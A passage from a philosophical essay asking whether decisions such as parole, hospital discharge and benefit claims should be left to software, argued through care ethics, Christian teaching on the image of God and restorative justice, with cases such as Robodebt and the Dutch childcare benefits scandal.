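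The same objection applies to some human decisions. An official who conscientiously refuses parole after reading the prisoner's file might satisfy Susienka. But for Noddings his refusal is hardly better than the system's letter, because he has never met the prisoner and has received nothing from him.

### A hospital discharge

Care ethicists tend to choose examples in which the machine got it wrong. Parks discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Its sensors detected her six seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, its designers had suppressed emergency braking, and the safety driver was not paying enough attention. Parks sees this as a failure of care, because nobody in the system noticed a vulnerable person. That description is fair, but any moral theory would condemn what happened, and better software might have prevented it.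 We need a case in which the software is right to find out what care adds.

Suppose an eighty-year-old widower is recovering in hospital from a broken hip. A program has his test results, his walking scores and a note that he lives alone. It recommends sending him home today with two visits a day from a home carer, and this is the best plan available.

A doctor who needs to free a bed could simply tell her patient that he is going home. If she follows Noddings, she first sits down to find out how things are for him. She would be glad to go home in his place, so she has to be careful not to assume that he is. He tells her he will manage, then mentions that his wife died in the house last winter and that he doesn't sleep much there. If the doctor takes this in, she is engrossed in Noddings's sense. For a moment she stops thinking about the bed and wants his nights to be bearable, which Noddings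 calls motivational displacement. If it is the end of a long shift and she feels nothing, she can still ask herself what the doctor she hopes to be would do.

Now the doctor has a conflict, because a patient in the emergency department is waiting for the bed. Noddings discusses a similar, smaller conflict: a woman has promised her husband an evening at the symphony, and their child falls ill. Noddings thinks no formula will settle it. The woman thinks the problem through, then looks again at both people before she decides. The doctor can now use the program to compare the risk of another night in hospital with the risk of a fall at home. She finds that no night visits are available and that staying would probably do her patient more harm than good. So she keeps to the original plan and goes back to tell him. He grumbles that he expected as much and asks her to ring his sister.

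The patient's grumbling does not spoil the caring relation, because he has recognized that the doctor was concerned about him, and his recognition completes it. If he had believed she only wanted to free up his bed, her caring would have been real but incomplete.

If the plan had appeared on a screen by his bed, the widower would have gone home on the same day with the same two visits. Noddings thinks a carer's attitude matters more to the person cared for than anything the carer does, and that people inwardly resent even a large favour if someone does it grudgingly. This seems exaggerated in a hospital, where most patients would take the right treatment from a cold doctor over the wrong treatment from a kind one. But few people would be indifferent between the two doctors if the treatment were the same, and the widower seems to have lost more than a pleasant chat. The loss is real, but usually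 smaller than the loss from a bad decision.

The example is artificial in one respect, because a doctor who heard about the bad nights would often change something, perhaps by ringing the sister before settling the plan. Much of what attention gives us is information, so the argument from care is partly an argument about accuracy.

### Moral distance

The doctor also has to look at the widower while she tells him. Some care ethicists think that AI does harm by removing moments like this, and they call the result moral distance. The idea goes back to the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who argued in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989) that it is hard to hurt a person we touch and easy to be cruel to one we neither see nor hear. He relied partly on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which fewer people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was in the same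 room.

AI can add two kinds of distance. The first is a lack of proximity, since the people who build a model may work far from those it is used to assess, years earlier or in another culture. An admissions model built in one country, for example, may give too low a score to applicants from another where top marks are much rarer. The second is bureaucratic. Staff defer to a score as they would to a superior, and so many people contribute to the outcome that none of them feels responsible for it and everyone can point to a rule. In 2021 the journalist Spencer Soper reported that Amazon was rating its delivery drivers by algorithm and dismissing some of them by automated email. A manager who had to dismiss a driver in person might first have heard about a locked gate or a flat tyre, and might have found it harder to go through with the dismissal.

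Distance has advantages too. Examiners mark scripts without names because closeness leads to favouritism, and a manager who knows her drivers may find it easier to dismiss the ones she dislikes. Milgram's evidence shows that closeness changes what people do to others, but not that it improves their decisions, and it gives no reason to object to a distant decision that is correct. Bauman was also writing about a bureaucracy staffed by people. Software can make such an office more distant, but a claimant who used to get form letters from a clerk he never met has not lost much closeness.

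### What carers lose

The loss can fall on the person who would have given care, as well as on the person judged. In *Carebots and Caregivers* (2011), the philosopher Shannon Vallor asked how robots that look after the old and the sick would affect the people who would otherwise do so. She argued that caring has internal goods, which people get only by caring. Someone who nurses a dying parent may learn patience and a kind of understanding that she could not have learned by paying for a machine. Vallor did not conclude that such robots are always bad, because an exhausted carer may need one to go on caring at all.

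Rousse makes a similar claim about AI in general. He treats care as a set of skills, including being open to what matters, putting a vague worry into words, making commitments without guarantees and keeping promises with others. These skills fade without practice, and a system that settles every doubt and picks the best option takes away the chances to practise them. A doctor who has read discharge plans off a screen for ten years may no longer notice when a patient who says he will manage is frightened.

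This is plausible, but Rousse's argument for it is philosophical, and he offers no measurements. He also concedes that care in his sense is morally neutral, since even a drug cartel cares about its business. Losing these skills is therefore a moral loss only if people would have used them well. And a patient could fairly object to a slower or worse decision made to keep up his doctor's skills. The argument works better for a profession or a whole society, which can ask how many such decisions it can hand over before its members no longer know how to make them.

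### Can an ethic that distrusts rules support a right?

Noddings's ethics does not easily support a ban on automated decisions or a right to a human one. She rejects the idea that if one person ought to do something, anyone in a sufficiently similar situation ought to do it too, because she thinks human encounters are rarely similar enough. She would tell a school that her son had been ill when he had not, if the truth would earn him a detention, and she declines to defend the lie by appealing to any principle. By similar reasoning, she might well let the program discharge a patient who was desperate to leave and faced a four-hour wait for the doctor.

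But Noddings keeps rules because they save people time and thought, and she says we should direct our efforts to maintaining conditions in which caring can flourish. She also shows how a rule can come out of caring. In her example, a professor must decide whether a student may deceive the subjects of his experiment. The professor pictures a person she knows being deceived, instead of weighing harms to an average subject, and her revulsion may be so strong that she proposes guidelines for all research of this sort. A hospital board could go through the same exercise with the message on the screen. In *Starting at Home* (2002), Noddings gave caring-about a larger role, as the motive for building just institutions in which people can care for one another.

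This reply supports many policies, such as requiring enough staff and giving them the authority to depart from a recommendation, but it does not establish a right that an individual could enforce in all circumstances.

### Offices that never cared

A second difficulty is that large offices rarely care for anyone in Noddings's sense. If a clerk processes sixty claims a day and never meets a claimant, replacing him with a program destroys no caring relation. Noddings would find this hard to deny, given what she says about agencies.

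A care ethicist can point out that caring may be brief. We care for a stranded motorist for as long as he needs help and then forget him, and a clerk could care for a claimant during a ten-minute telephone call. People can also be moved unexpectedly. Noddings describes a lunch with a colleague she had never respected, who began to talk about his wartime service in the navy. Her professional opinion of him stayed the same, but she could never again be wholly without regard for him. A clerk can be moved in a similar way, but on Haugeland's view a program cannot.

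The value of this possibility depends on the office. Automation may destroy something valuable where clerks have time to talk and some freedom to act. If they have neither, the care ethicist's complaint is against the office, and it would have been equally valid before anyone installed the software.

### Strangers, and the people who do the caring

Claudia Card, a feminist critic of Noddings, argued in the journal *Hypatia* in 1990 that an ethic based entirely on caring leaves out most of the people we can harm, because we will never know them individually. Noddings places each of us at the centre of widening circles, with family in the innermost one, and admits that nearness has great power over us. But decisions about parole and benefits are nearly always about strangers. An official guided by engrossment may do more for an applicant who speaks well or reminds him of his brother, and fixed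 rules guard against that sort of whim.

Noddings says that we must receive the stranger as an individual, though she admits that a caring person dreads the stranger's arrival because she may be unable to meet his claim on her. Noddings therefore calls for fairness to strangers, but her account does not secure it. Later care ethicists such as Virginia Held accept that care also needs justice. In the hospital, a public rule could settle who has priority for a bed, and the doctor could attend to each patient within that rule. This answers most of Card's point, but care ethicists who accept it concede that part of the decision belongs to an impartial procedure, which a program might run well.

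Noddings often models care on a mother and child. Sarah Hoagland thought this a bad model for relations between adults, because the care runs mostly one way and a woman who withdraws from someone who exploits her appears to become morally worse. A similar worry applies to automation, because requiring human attention at every decision makes demands on someone's time and feelings, and in hospitals and care homes that person is often a badly paid woman.

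Noddings partly answers this. She allows that a carer can become so burdened that she needs her own sympathy, and she says that the cared-for can make caring easier or harder by how he responds. But she is describing individuals, and the burden Hoagland has in mind comes from how a society divides its work. Other care theorists deal with this better. Parks cites Eva Feder Kittay's point that carers are themselves dependent on wages, recognition and rest. An institution that wants its staff to attend to people therefore has to look after the staff, which may include relieving them of some tasks.

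### When automation frees time for care

If a program writes the discharge letters and checks the drug charts, the doctor may gain ten minutes to spend with the widower. Care ethicists have good reason to welcome this, and in recent work they mostly do. Parks calls a system that extends a carer's abilities a "care prosthesis". One example is a small humanoid robot that helps autistic children practise eye contact and taking turns, while a therapist stays in the room and ends each session with practice between people. For Parks, AI goes wrong when it is treated as having the authority to replace the caring relationship.

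In *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, Sim and Choo (2026) find a similar line in two of their earlier studies. In one, people tried prototypes of AI agents that would speak for a patient who could no longer decide about treatment. They asked whether the agent would make their decision or the right decision, and were wary of one that seemed to improve on what they had said. Yet an agent with narrow limits could spare relatives some guesswork in a crisis. In the other study, on peer support for mental health, volunteers welcomed optional prompts from an AI system but felt that directive ones took responsibility away from them. The paper is a short position piece, and its evidence is more about what people want from such systems than about how the systems affect care over time.

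The time a program saves does not automatically go to patients. A hospital manager can use the same ten minutes to give the doctor another patient, in which case the program saves money but nobody receives more care.

Suppose the time does go to patients, and the hospital divides the work so that the program makes the decision and a nurse sits with the widower and listens. Noddings has no obvious objection to the nurse, since the example of the man who stays away from the woman he loves shows that a person can care without being able to act. But if the nurse learns about the bad nights and cannot change the plan, she can only console him, and after a few months she may well stop asking. The argument from care therefore requires that whoever attends to a person can also change what happens to him, by delaying the discharge or sending back the parole refusal. It does not require her to have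 made the original decision.

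## How do Christians get from the image of God to human responsibility for machines?

Kantians and care ethicists ask what the people who judge a prisoner owe him. Christians who appeal to the image of God think that these people also owe something to God, who made both the prisoner and his judges and put human beings in charge of the earth. The argument starts from a few verses of Genesis, and its conclusions depend heavily on how one interprets the image.

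### The verses and their readings

In Genesis 1:26–28, God decides to make human beings in his image and to give them dominion over the fish, the birds, the animals and all the earth. He creates them male and female, blesses them, and tells them to fill the earth and subdue it. He does not explain what the image consists of.

The image comes up again after the Flood, in Genesis 9:6, where God tells Noah that if anyone sheds human blood, a human being shall shed his, because God made humankind in his image. Human wickedness had brought on the Flood, so people can evidently behave very badly without losing the image, and a prisoner with a terrible record has it as much as the parole board does. The word "because" may explain either why killing a person is so grave or why human beings have the authority to punish the killer. Some translators remove the second possibility by rendering the Hebrew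 as "for that person" instead of "by a human being". Christians who argue from the image to AI need both ideas, since they claim that the person judged has a special worth and that other people are responsible for judging him.

*Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Dorobantu, 2022) reviews, in light of intelligent machines, the three main ways theologians have understood the image of God. The oldest reading treats the image as a capacity, usually reason, and owes much to Aristotle's view of human beings as rational animals. Many modern biblical scholars see it as an office. In the ancient Near East, people called a king the image of a god because he ruled on the god's behalf, and the writer of Genesis gives this title to everyone. Others, including the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, find the image in relationships. On this view, God is a Trinity of persons, and human beings reflect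 him in their relationships with him and with one another.

On the capacity reading, a machine is unfit to judge because it lacks the capacities that judging requires. On the office reading, people are accountable to God for what their tools do. The relational reading suggests that someone should meet the person whose life a decision will change.

### Capacity, and what a machine lacks

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on AI from two of the Holy See's offices, draws on all three readings, but its case against machines as moral judges rests mostly on capacity. It follows Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing two sides of human intelligence. Intellect grasps a truth directly, and reason works towards a judgment step by step. In this tradition, "rational" covers willing, loving and choosing as well as knowing. An AI system, by contrast, processes data to imitate some of the products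 of intelligence.

One can argue from there that judging someone means looking for what is good in his case, choosing freely and accepting the consequences. This takes freedom and a conscience, which the Vatican holds that human beings have and machines do not. A system's output may therefore match a wise judge's decision even though no one has judged the case. The note quotes Pope Francis as saying that a machine makes a technical choice among possibilities, while human beings are capable of deciding in their hearts.

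Francis said this at the G7 summit in Italy in June 2024, where he also discussed programs that help judges decide whether to let prisoners serve their sentences at home, a decision similar to parole. He objected that people go on developing and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account. As a claim about forecasting, this is doubtful, because a tool that gives a man a 40 per cent chance of reoffending already allows for the possibility that he won't. The remark makes more sense as a point about judging. When a judge asks a prisoner whether he has changed, she leaves it partly to him to show who he now is, and he cannot do that through a score based on his age at first arrest.

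The capacity argument resembles Susienka's claim that an AI system cannot bear the weight of a decision, and it has a similar weakness. At one point the Vatican says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, a claim about engineering that could become false. Elsewhere it treats the difference between humans and AI as one of kind. No test could overturn that second claim, however much AI improves, because the note rejects assessing intelligence by outputs alone. But that also leaves anyone who doesn't already share the Christian view of the soul with little reason to accept the claim.

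According to Dorobantu, the capacity reading has few adherents today because biologists have found most of the supposedly unique human abilities, at least in rudimentary form, in other animals. AI poses another problem for this reading. We may be more rational than chimpanzees, but it no longer looks safe to assume that nothing is more rational than we are.

Disability raises a more serious objection, since it bears on whom we may harm. If the image is the power of reason, then a baby, a man in a coma and a woman with a profound intellectual disability seem to have less of it than a professor, or none. Few Christians would accept that. Catholics usually reply that the capacity belongs to human nature, whether or not a particular person can use it. Aquinas wrote that everyone has a natural aptitude for understanding and loving God. The Vatican likewise says that a person's worth does not depend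 on skills or achievements, and mentions unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering.

This reply preserves the claim that the man in the coma has the image of God, but it weakens the argument about AI. He cannot judge anybody, so having the image can't be enough to make someone fit to judge. A judge also needs working abilities, and whether a machine could have those is again an open question.

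### Office, and the account that people owe to God

The office reading avoids comparing abilities. A king's governor holds his post because the king appointed him, so he does not lose it when someone cleverer moves into the province. He exercises the king's authority and must report to the king on how he has used it. If human beings are God's governors on earth, they must also report to God on what they do with their tools.

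The Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, the public policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention, released *Artificial Intelligence: An Evangelical Statement of Principles* in Washington in April 2019. Christianity Today (2019) counted about 65 initial signatories, including the convention's president, J. D. Greear. The signatories hold that God entrusted dominion over creation to humans alone, and that people should not cede their moral accountability to any AI system. They allow such systems to inform moral decisions (Word&Way, *Evangelicals Issue Principles on Benefits, Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, 2019), but deny that a system can have moral agency or responsibility. The Biblical Recorder, a Baptist newspaper, quotes them as saying that each human being has "intrinsic and equal worth, dignity, and moral agency, distinct from all creation". They add that only humans will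 face God's judgment, both for their own actions and for what their tools have done.

The signatories leave no room for Matthias's responsibility gap, because some human being will have to account for whatever a tool does. In Exodus 32, Aaron gives the kind of excuse they want to rule out. His brother Moses demands to know why he made the people a golden calf to worship, and Aaron answers that he threw their gold into the fire "and out came this calf", although he had shaped it himself with a tool. An official who tells a prisoner that the system produced a high score is saying something similar.

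But Aaron knew what he was making. The harder case is the user who could not have known, and biblical law treats it more leniently. Under Exodus 21:28–29, an owner whose ox gores someone to death is not liable unless the ox had a habit of goring and people had warned him. That is close to the control condition that produces the responsibility gap. The evangelical signatories could say that God examines people more closely than a court does, but it would still be odd for God to condemn a hospital for a software fault that no one could have found.

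The Vatican has a better answer. It says that those who use AI for a task and follow its results are ultimately responsible for the power they have delegated. A parole board may be unable to predict what a system will recommend, but it can decide whether to follow the recommendations anyway. If it does, its members are responsible for taking that risk. This closes much of the gap, but it doesn't show that anyone has taken responsibility for a particular refusal of parole, because a board could accept responsibility for the whole system when it was installed and never think about individual prisoners again.

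The note partly answers this worry. It quotes an account of responsibility as care for others, "more than simply accounting for results achieved". It also calls for accountability at each stage of a decision, with ultimate responsibility resting on the human decision-makers. In the Louisiana case, those accountable would include the researchers who built the score, the legislators who made it decisive and the officials who wrote to Calvin Alexander. Dividing responsibility this way can leave nobody answering for the decision. Ultimate responsibility is meant to prevent that, but in Louisiana it is hard to say who would bear it, since the officials had no choice and the legislators never saw the file.

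The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) took these questions to a higher level of church teaching. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII had addressed the conditions of industrial workers. As *Magnifica Humanitas: A comprehensive reading* points out, *Antiqua et Nova* was the work of Vatican departments, whereas an encyclical has the full weight of Catholic social teaching. Leo considers what AI lacks in paragraphs 97–99. In paragraphs 104–106 and 108–109 he turns to the neutrality of technology, accountability at each stage and participation. (He also writes about mercy, weapons and whose morality an AI system carries.)

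Neutrality matters to the office reading because only the user would have to answer for the result of a neutral tool. The Vatican had already argued in 2025 that technology is not neutral, since developers, owners and regulators build their own view of the world into it. On that view, the designers of a risk score have done part of the judging, so they must answer for the result too.

Participation matters because in Genesis 1:28 God gives the office to all of humankind, not to a king or a class of experts. If a few companies design the systems that help govern everyone else, they in practice hold an office that was meant to be shared. On this argument, a prisoner could object even to a perfectly accurate system if people like him had no say in how it would assess them. He could object equally to a parole law that a small group of officials wrote.

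### A mandate to delegate?

Christians can also use the command to rule the earth to argue for automation. The evangelical signatories describe making AI, where it accords with God's will, as obedience to "the divine command to steward creation". Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) quotes this passage with approval. The Vatican likewise calls technical work a collaboration with God in perfecting the visible world. If making good tools is part of ruling the earth, it is natural to think that using them is too.

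Suppose a system would keep fewer harmless people in prison than a parole board does. A steward who refuses to use it because he wants to make the decisions himself looks rather like the servant in Jesus's parable of the talents who buries his master's money. The master holds the servant responsible for what he did with the money, and does not excuse him for having kept it himself.

Dorobantu imagines a superintelligent system that governs the world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "sovereign", and asks how humans could still claim to be God's representatives if it were the better steward. He thinks it would not have to be very good to surpass us, because people have inflicted enormous suffering on farm animals and are heating the atmosphere. He also expects that we would give it power willingly, for convenience, rather than be conquered.

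Dorobantu replies that ruling the earth involves more than administration. He draws on the Romanian Orthodox theologian Dumitru Stăniloae, who held that humans have a priestly task of raising the material world up to God through their own free work, so that God and humanity can meet in it. A machine that managed forests perfectly would not be doing this, because the point of the task is the love between God and the people who carry it out. This may well save the idea that humans have a special vocation, but it does little to show that a human should decide whether a prisoner gets parole, which looks like the sort of worldly administration that Dorobantu admits AI might do better.

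Augustine suggests a reply that fits the prisoner's case more closely. In *The City of God* he observes that God gave human beings dominion over the animals but not over one another, which is why the first righteous men were shepherds and not kings. Genesis 1 supports him, since it tells people to rule fish, birds, cattle and crawling things, but not other people. The command to subdue the earth might therefore permit a farmer to let a computer run his irrigation without permitting a state to let one decide what happens to its prisoners. Authority over another person made in God's image would need some other source, and would be more limited as a result. One might add that machines are among the things people rule, so letting one decide whether a man goes free reverses the order of creation.

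I think the last step is too quick.

A prison wall also restricts a man, but it is people who rule him, using the wall. Officials who understand a system and take responsibility for its results are likewise ruling through a tool. Augustine's point applies once they let the output decide the case and could not themselves explain why the man should stay in prison.

### Relation, and the need to meet

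The Vatican holds that human intelligence is most fully expressed in dialogue and solidarity, and that love of God is inseparable from love of one's neighbour. It says empathy requires someone who can listen, recognise another person as unique and grasp the meaning even of that person's silences, which AI can only simulate. *The Work of Our Hands*, a later guide for churches from the Southern Baptist ERLC, takes a similar view. It describes human community as messy, slow and inefficient, and tells Christians not to cede "relational ground" to machines.

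Both documents are more about friends, pastors and teachers than parole boards. Applying them to decisions about people requires a further premise, that a judgment which reshapes someone's life is an encounter between two bearers of the image and should be conducted as one. Christians can support this premise with Matthew 25, where Jesus tells the righteous that when they visited people in prison they were visiting him. Like Noddings's ethics, the relational reading therefore counts against an official who refuses parole without meeting the prisoner, as well as against a machine.

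This relational view may not exclude machines. Much of this theology borrows from the Jewish philosopher Martin Buber, whose *I and Thou* (1923) contrasts meeting another being as a "Thou" with using it as an "It". Buber thought that people could meet a tree or a cat as a Thou, and that they treat one another as an It much of the time. Burdett argues in *Personhood and Creation in an Age of Robots and AI* that Buber and others in this tradition allowed for such relations with objects, even while they criticised technology. A theologian could insist that a true relation must be mutual, but that would again risk excluding people with severe disabilities, some of whom cannot respond in any way that others recognise.

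Dorobantu warns that theologians also cannot simply declare that machines lack consciousness, because no one has a convincing theory of why some things are conscious and others are not. The common argument that a computer cannot be conscious because it only follows an algorithm would also rule out human consciousness, since a scientist could describe the brain in similar terms. The question now extends to existing AI models. In *Debating AI. Noreen Herzfeld asks*, a 2026 issue of the theologian Ted Peters's newsletter, Herzfeld, who teaches both computer science and theology, considers whether Anthropic's model Claude would warrant dignity if it were conscious.

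Dorobantu himself thinks even a conscious AI would probably be too unlike us for human-like relationships. We seek one another out because we are mortal and incomplete, and we risk being hurt. A program with backup copies runs no such risk, and he expects it to be too coldly rational to want to take one. Christians believe that God made himself vulnerable in Jesus, so on this view people resemble God more in their weakness than in their intelligence. In *Could Robots Become Religious?*, Dorobantu (2024) similarly doubts that AI will take up religion, because its intelligence is of an alien type.

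The prediction about cold rationality fits the Go-playing program that opens his 2022 article better than it fits a language model trained on human writing. The point about vulnerability is stronger, because a system that wrongly refuses a man parole has nothing of its own at stake. But that point is about love and friendship, and we do not usually want judges to be vulnerable to the people before them. We protect their salaries and tenure so that they won't be. A prisoner might reasonably want a judge who knows what it is to lose time with a child or to be afraid of dying in a cell. This gives him a reason to prefer a human judge, but it does not show that any other kind would wrong him.

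### The image as a gift

Many theologians now say that the image of God is a standing God gives people, not something they have or do. The ERLC guide grounds human dignity in what God says about people rather than in their performance, usefulness or capacities. The Dutch ethicist Hans Reinders defended a similar view in *Receiving the Gift of Friendship* (2008), which starts from people with profound intellectual disabilities. If their humanity depended on reasoning, or even on returning affection, some of them would not count as human. For Reinders, it depends instead on God's friendship towards them, which does not require a response.

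This reading deals with disability better than any of the others, and it makes comparisons with AI less threatening, since people can't lose the image to a more intelligent machine if they didn't earn it through intelligence. But because the image is God's gift, Christians who take this view can't prove that he would never give the same standing to something people had built. They can only say that nothing in scripture suggests he has.

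It also leaves open who should judge. The gift explains why the prisoner matters, but the man in the coma has received it too, and he cannot judge anyone. To support a duty to decide, its defenders have to bring back the office and the abilities needed to carry it out. Recent Catholic work combines these ideas. In the preface to *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green 2025), Bishop Paul Tighe describes human agency as relational and rooted in the image of God, and as including intellect, free will and stewardship. He distinguishes between freedom from interference and freedom to pursue the good. A board member who copies down a score is free in the first sense, since no one is forcing him, but he is not using his freedom to seek what is good for the prisoner and for everyone else.

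On this combined view, the case for human authority over a competent machine rests on God's having given the charge to human beings, and no longer on the machine's being stupid or empty. A trustee is in a similar position. She may hire an accountant who understands money far better than she does, and she would be foolish to ignore his advice. But if a beneficiary asks why she sold the house, she cannot reply that the accountant's software recommended it and she never looked into it. The duty to consider the beneficiary's interests was hers, and she neglected it even if the sale was a good one.

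A sceptic can answer that we make trustees give reasons because they might cheat or blunder, and that we would stop asking if we had something more reliable. That may be right for most trusts. The Christian reply is that God gave people charge of one another because he wanted them to do the work, not merely to get it done, since he could have done it better himself. Someone who believes this has a reason to think that a correct refusal of parole can still be a failure of duty.

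## Why do restorative traditions want a person who can answer, repair and forgive?

Kantians, care ethicists and Christians mostly ask what a decision-maker owes someone while deciding, whereas advocates of restorative justice are more interested in what happens after a harm. They developed their ideas for crime, and a state commits no crime by correctly refusing parole, so the ideas need some adapting before they apply to automated decisions.

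### Who owns a conflict

The movement's best-known argument comes from the Norwegian criminologist Nils Christie, who claimed in *Conflicts as Property* (1977) that industrial societies have too little open conflict because professionals take conflicts away from the people involved. A burglary begins as a matter between a burglar and a householder, but at the trial it becomes one between the burglar and the state, and lawyers decide which facts are relevant. Christie thought the victim therefore loses twice, first to the offender and then to the state. The burglar loses something too, because he sits through an argument about how much he should suffer but never has to explain himself to the person whose opinion of him might matter most, and who might have forgiven him.

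Christie used "property" to mean a right to take part, not a right to money. He sketched a court that would first establish whether the accused had broken the law. It would then ask what the offender could do for the victim, then what the neighbourhood could do, and finally what the state could do. It would consider punishment only after that.

Howard Zehr, an American criminologist, made this into a general theory in *Changing Lenses* (1990). He sees crime as a violation of people and relationships that creates obligations, above all to make things right. Advocates of restorative justice often cite a case from Elmira, Ontario, where two young men vandalised 22 properties in one night in 1974. A probation officer persuaded the judge to let them meet the owners. The men went door to door, admitted what they had done, learned what the damage had cost, and repaid the losses within months.

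Christie's complaint also applies to software. If lawyers take a conflict away from its owners by deciding which facts count, the designers of a risk score do so more thoroughly, and years before the conflict begins. But a parole board that asks only about risk factors does much the same thing, and software that helped two neighbours settle a dispute without lawyers might return the conflict to them. Restorative programmes have not reliably returned conflicts to their owners. Wood and Suzuki (2020), in *Are conflicts property?*, argue that these programmes now operate within very unequal justice systems, and they find little evidence that people come to own their conflicts in ways that don't repeat existing inequalities.

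### Ubuntu and the truth commission

Archbishop Desmond Tutu, who chaired South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission from 1996, gave restorative justice a different foundation. He explained the commission's work through ubuntu, a southern African idea often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. If my humanity depends on yours, a torturer damages his own humanity along with his victim's, and the community has a reason to restore both. The commission could grant amnesty to people who fully disclosed their political crimes, but it could not require them to apologise, and it refused most applications.

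Sabelo Mhlambi, who applied ubuntu to AI, argues that AI developers have relied on a Western view that rationality makes someone a person. Wright's *Research summary* (2020) describes Mhlambi's alternative, that what makes someone a person is how she strives to bring out her relations with other people. Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) concludes that the harms of automated decision-making are violations of this relational personhood. On this view, if a score keeps a man in prison, his children and neighbours also have a complaint, because they are worse off even though the system assessed only him. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) makes the related point that data can affect people other than the individual who consented to its use.

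Ubuntu is also demanding in practice. Mhlambi told an interviewer that a process that seeks fairness and consensus will always be slow, and that this is fine (Berkman Klein Center, 2020), but a prisoner waiting for a hearing may not find the delay acceptable. Mhlambi's conclusion alone also does not show that a person must make each decision, since a community could in principle use the same slow process to agree on the rules that a system applies.

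Other work connects restorative ideas with computing, but much of it deals with related problems. Jenny Davis, Apryl Williams and Michael Yang argued in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021) that designers should build systems to correct past injustice, and several researchers have proposed restorative methods for harassment on social media. Christie, Zehr and Tutu wrote about crimes and political violence. The claim that a parole board or a benefits office must keep a human decision-maker is an inference from their work, and the two arguments that follow are reconstructions.

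### An apology needs someone to make it

Suppose a benefits agency wrongly tells a woman that it has overpaid her by thousands of pounds, and she borrows from her sister to pay it back. The agency owes her the money and probably an apology. A person who apologises properly admits that they acted wrongly, intends to act differently, and accepts that the woman may not forgive them. A system can print an apology, but it has no act of its own to admit and loses nothing if she refuses to forgive. If no person made the judgment, she can get her money back without ever finding anyone who can explain why they thought she had cheated.

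This argument is backward-looking, so it applies only where a decision was wrong. Its defenders can reply that nobody knows beforehand which decisions will be wrong, so someone has to answer for all of them. That seems right, but a person can answer for a decision without having made it.

A person can sometimes acknowledge their part in a harm without being to blame for it. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and we would think worse of him if he shrugged it off. An official who relied on a reasonable system might likewise go to the woman and say, "I was part of what happened." That would give the woman something an insurance payment does not, although Matthias's responsibility gap, where no one is fairly to blame, would remain.

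Many victims want more than compensation. Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, distinguishes between finding someone to pay compensation when a machine does harm, which the law can do fairly easily, and finding someone who deserves punishment. Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause more harm as they take on more work. Robots lack the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers often neither intended the harm nor were reckless about it. So people will want retribution but find no proper target for it, which he calls a retribution gap.

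Danaher considers making company managers answer for their robots as commanders answer for their troops. But many people thought the American prosecution of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita was unjust, because he was executed for crimes he allegedly did not know his soldiers were committing. If courts find no culprit, people may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the law. Danaher also sees an opportunity for anyone who wants a less retributive system, since the public might be more willing to listen when there is nobody to punish.

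Restorative justice could fill that space, but some of the evidence Danaher cites suggests this would be difficult. The psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley found that people are unlikely to support restorative alternatives that include no retribution. A meeting with a regretful official might leave the woman in our example as angry as before.

In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) replies that we should not give much weight to this anger. He draws on the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, who argues that anger evolved because punishing people had useful results, such as deterring them. If so, our feeling that punishment is right regardless of its results is poor evidence that it is right. Kraaijeveld compares retributive feelings to implicit biases, which we can learn to control. He suggests that we rehearse a plan to think that retribution is not the right response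 whenever we hear of a robot causing harm and can identify nobody to blame.

Kraaijeveld illustrates the danger with events in Arizona. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, people near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. The vans belonged to another company, Waymo, and had different drivers and a different manufacturer. He admits that we can't be certain the attackers wanted retribution, but if they did, they attacked the wrong target.

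His reply is persuasive about scapegoats, but it creates a problem for restorative justice. One could give a similar evolutionary account of our wish for apologies, which also help people keep living and working together. If the origin of a feeling undermines it, the woman's wish for an apology is undermined as much as her wish for revenge. The better defence of restorative justice is that it does people good. In 2013 Heather Strang and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of face-to-face conferences between offenders and victims, and found somewhat less reoffending and more satisfied victims. But both sides had agreed to meet before the researchers assigned them to groups, so we can learn little from the trials about people who would rather not meet.

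### Two benefits scandals

Australia's Robodebt scheme, though it involved no AI in the modern sense, shows what people ask for when an automated process has wronged them. From 2016 the government took people's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what they had told the benefits office. Anyone with irregular work could seem to have under-reported their earnings. Staff had previously investigated such discrepancies, but the new system sent letters asking recipients to prove that they owed nothing. The early letters did not include the helpline's phone number.

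The government ended the averaging in late 2019, when a court declared one such debt unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. It later settled a class action. Hundreds of people objected to its terms, and the judge who approved the settlement in 2021 noted that many of them wrote of their shame at being branded welfare cheats. A refund does not directly address that shame, because someone with authority has to say that the accusation was false.

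Scott Morrison, then prime minister, told parliament in June 2020 that he would apologise for any hurt or harm. As social services minister, he had taken the proposal for the scheme to cabinet in 2015. In 2023 a royal commission found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled, the main wrong it attributed to him, and he rejected the finding. Having a responsible person available is evidently not enough if he won't accept that he did what others hold him responsible for.

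In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a machine-learning model scored applications for risk, but officials made the decisions that ruined people. The tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded back a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature. Officials based the demands for full repayment on a strict reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. The self-learning model was used from 2013. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that lacking Dutch nationality raised the risk score, and that officials who checked the high-scoring applications were not told why the model had picked them.

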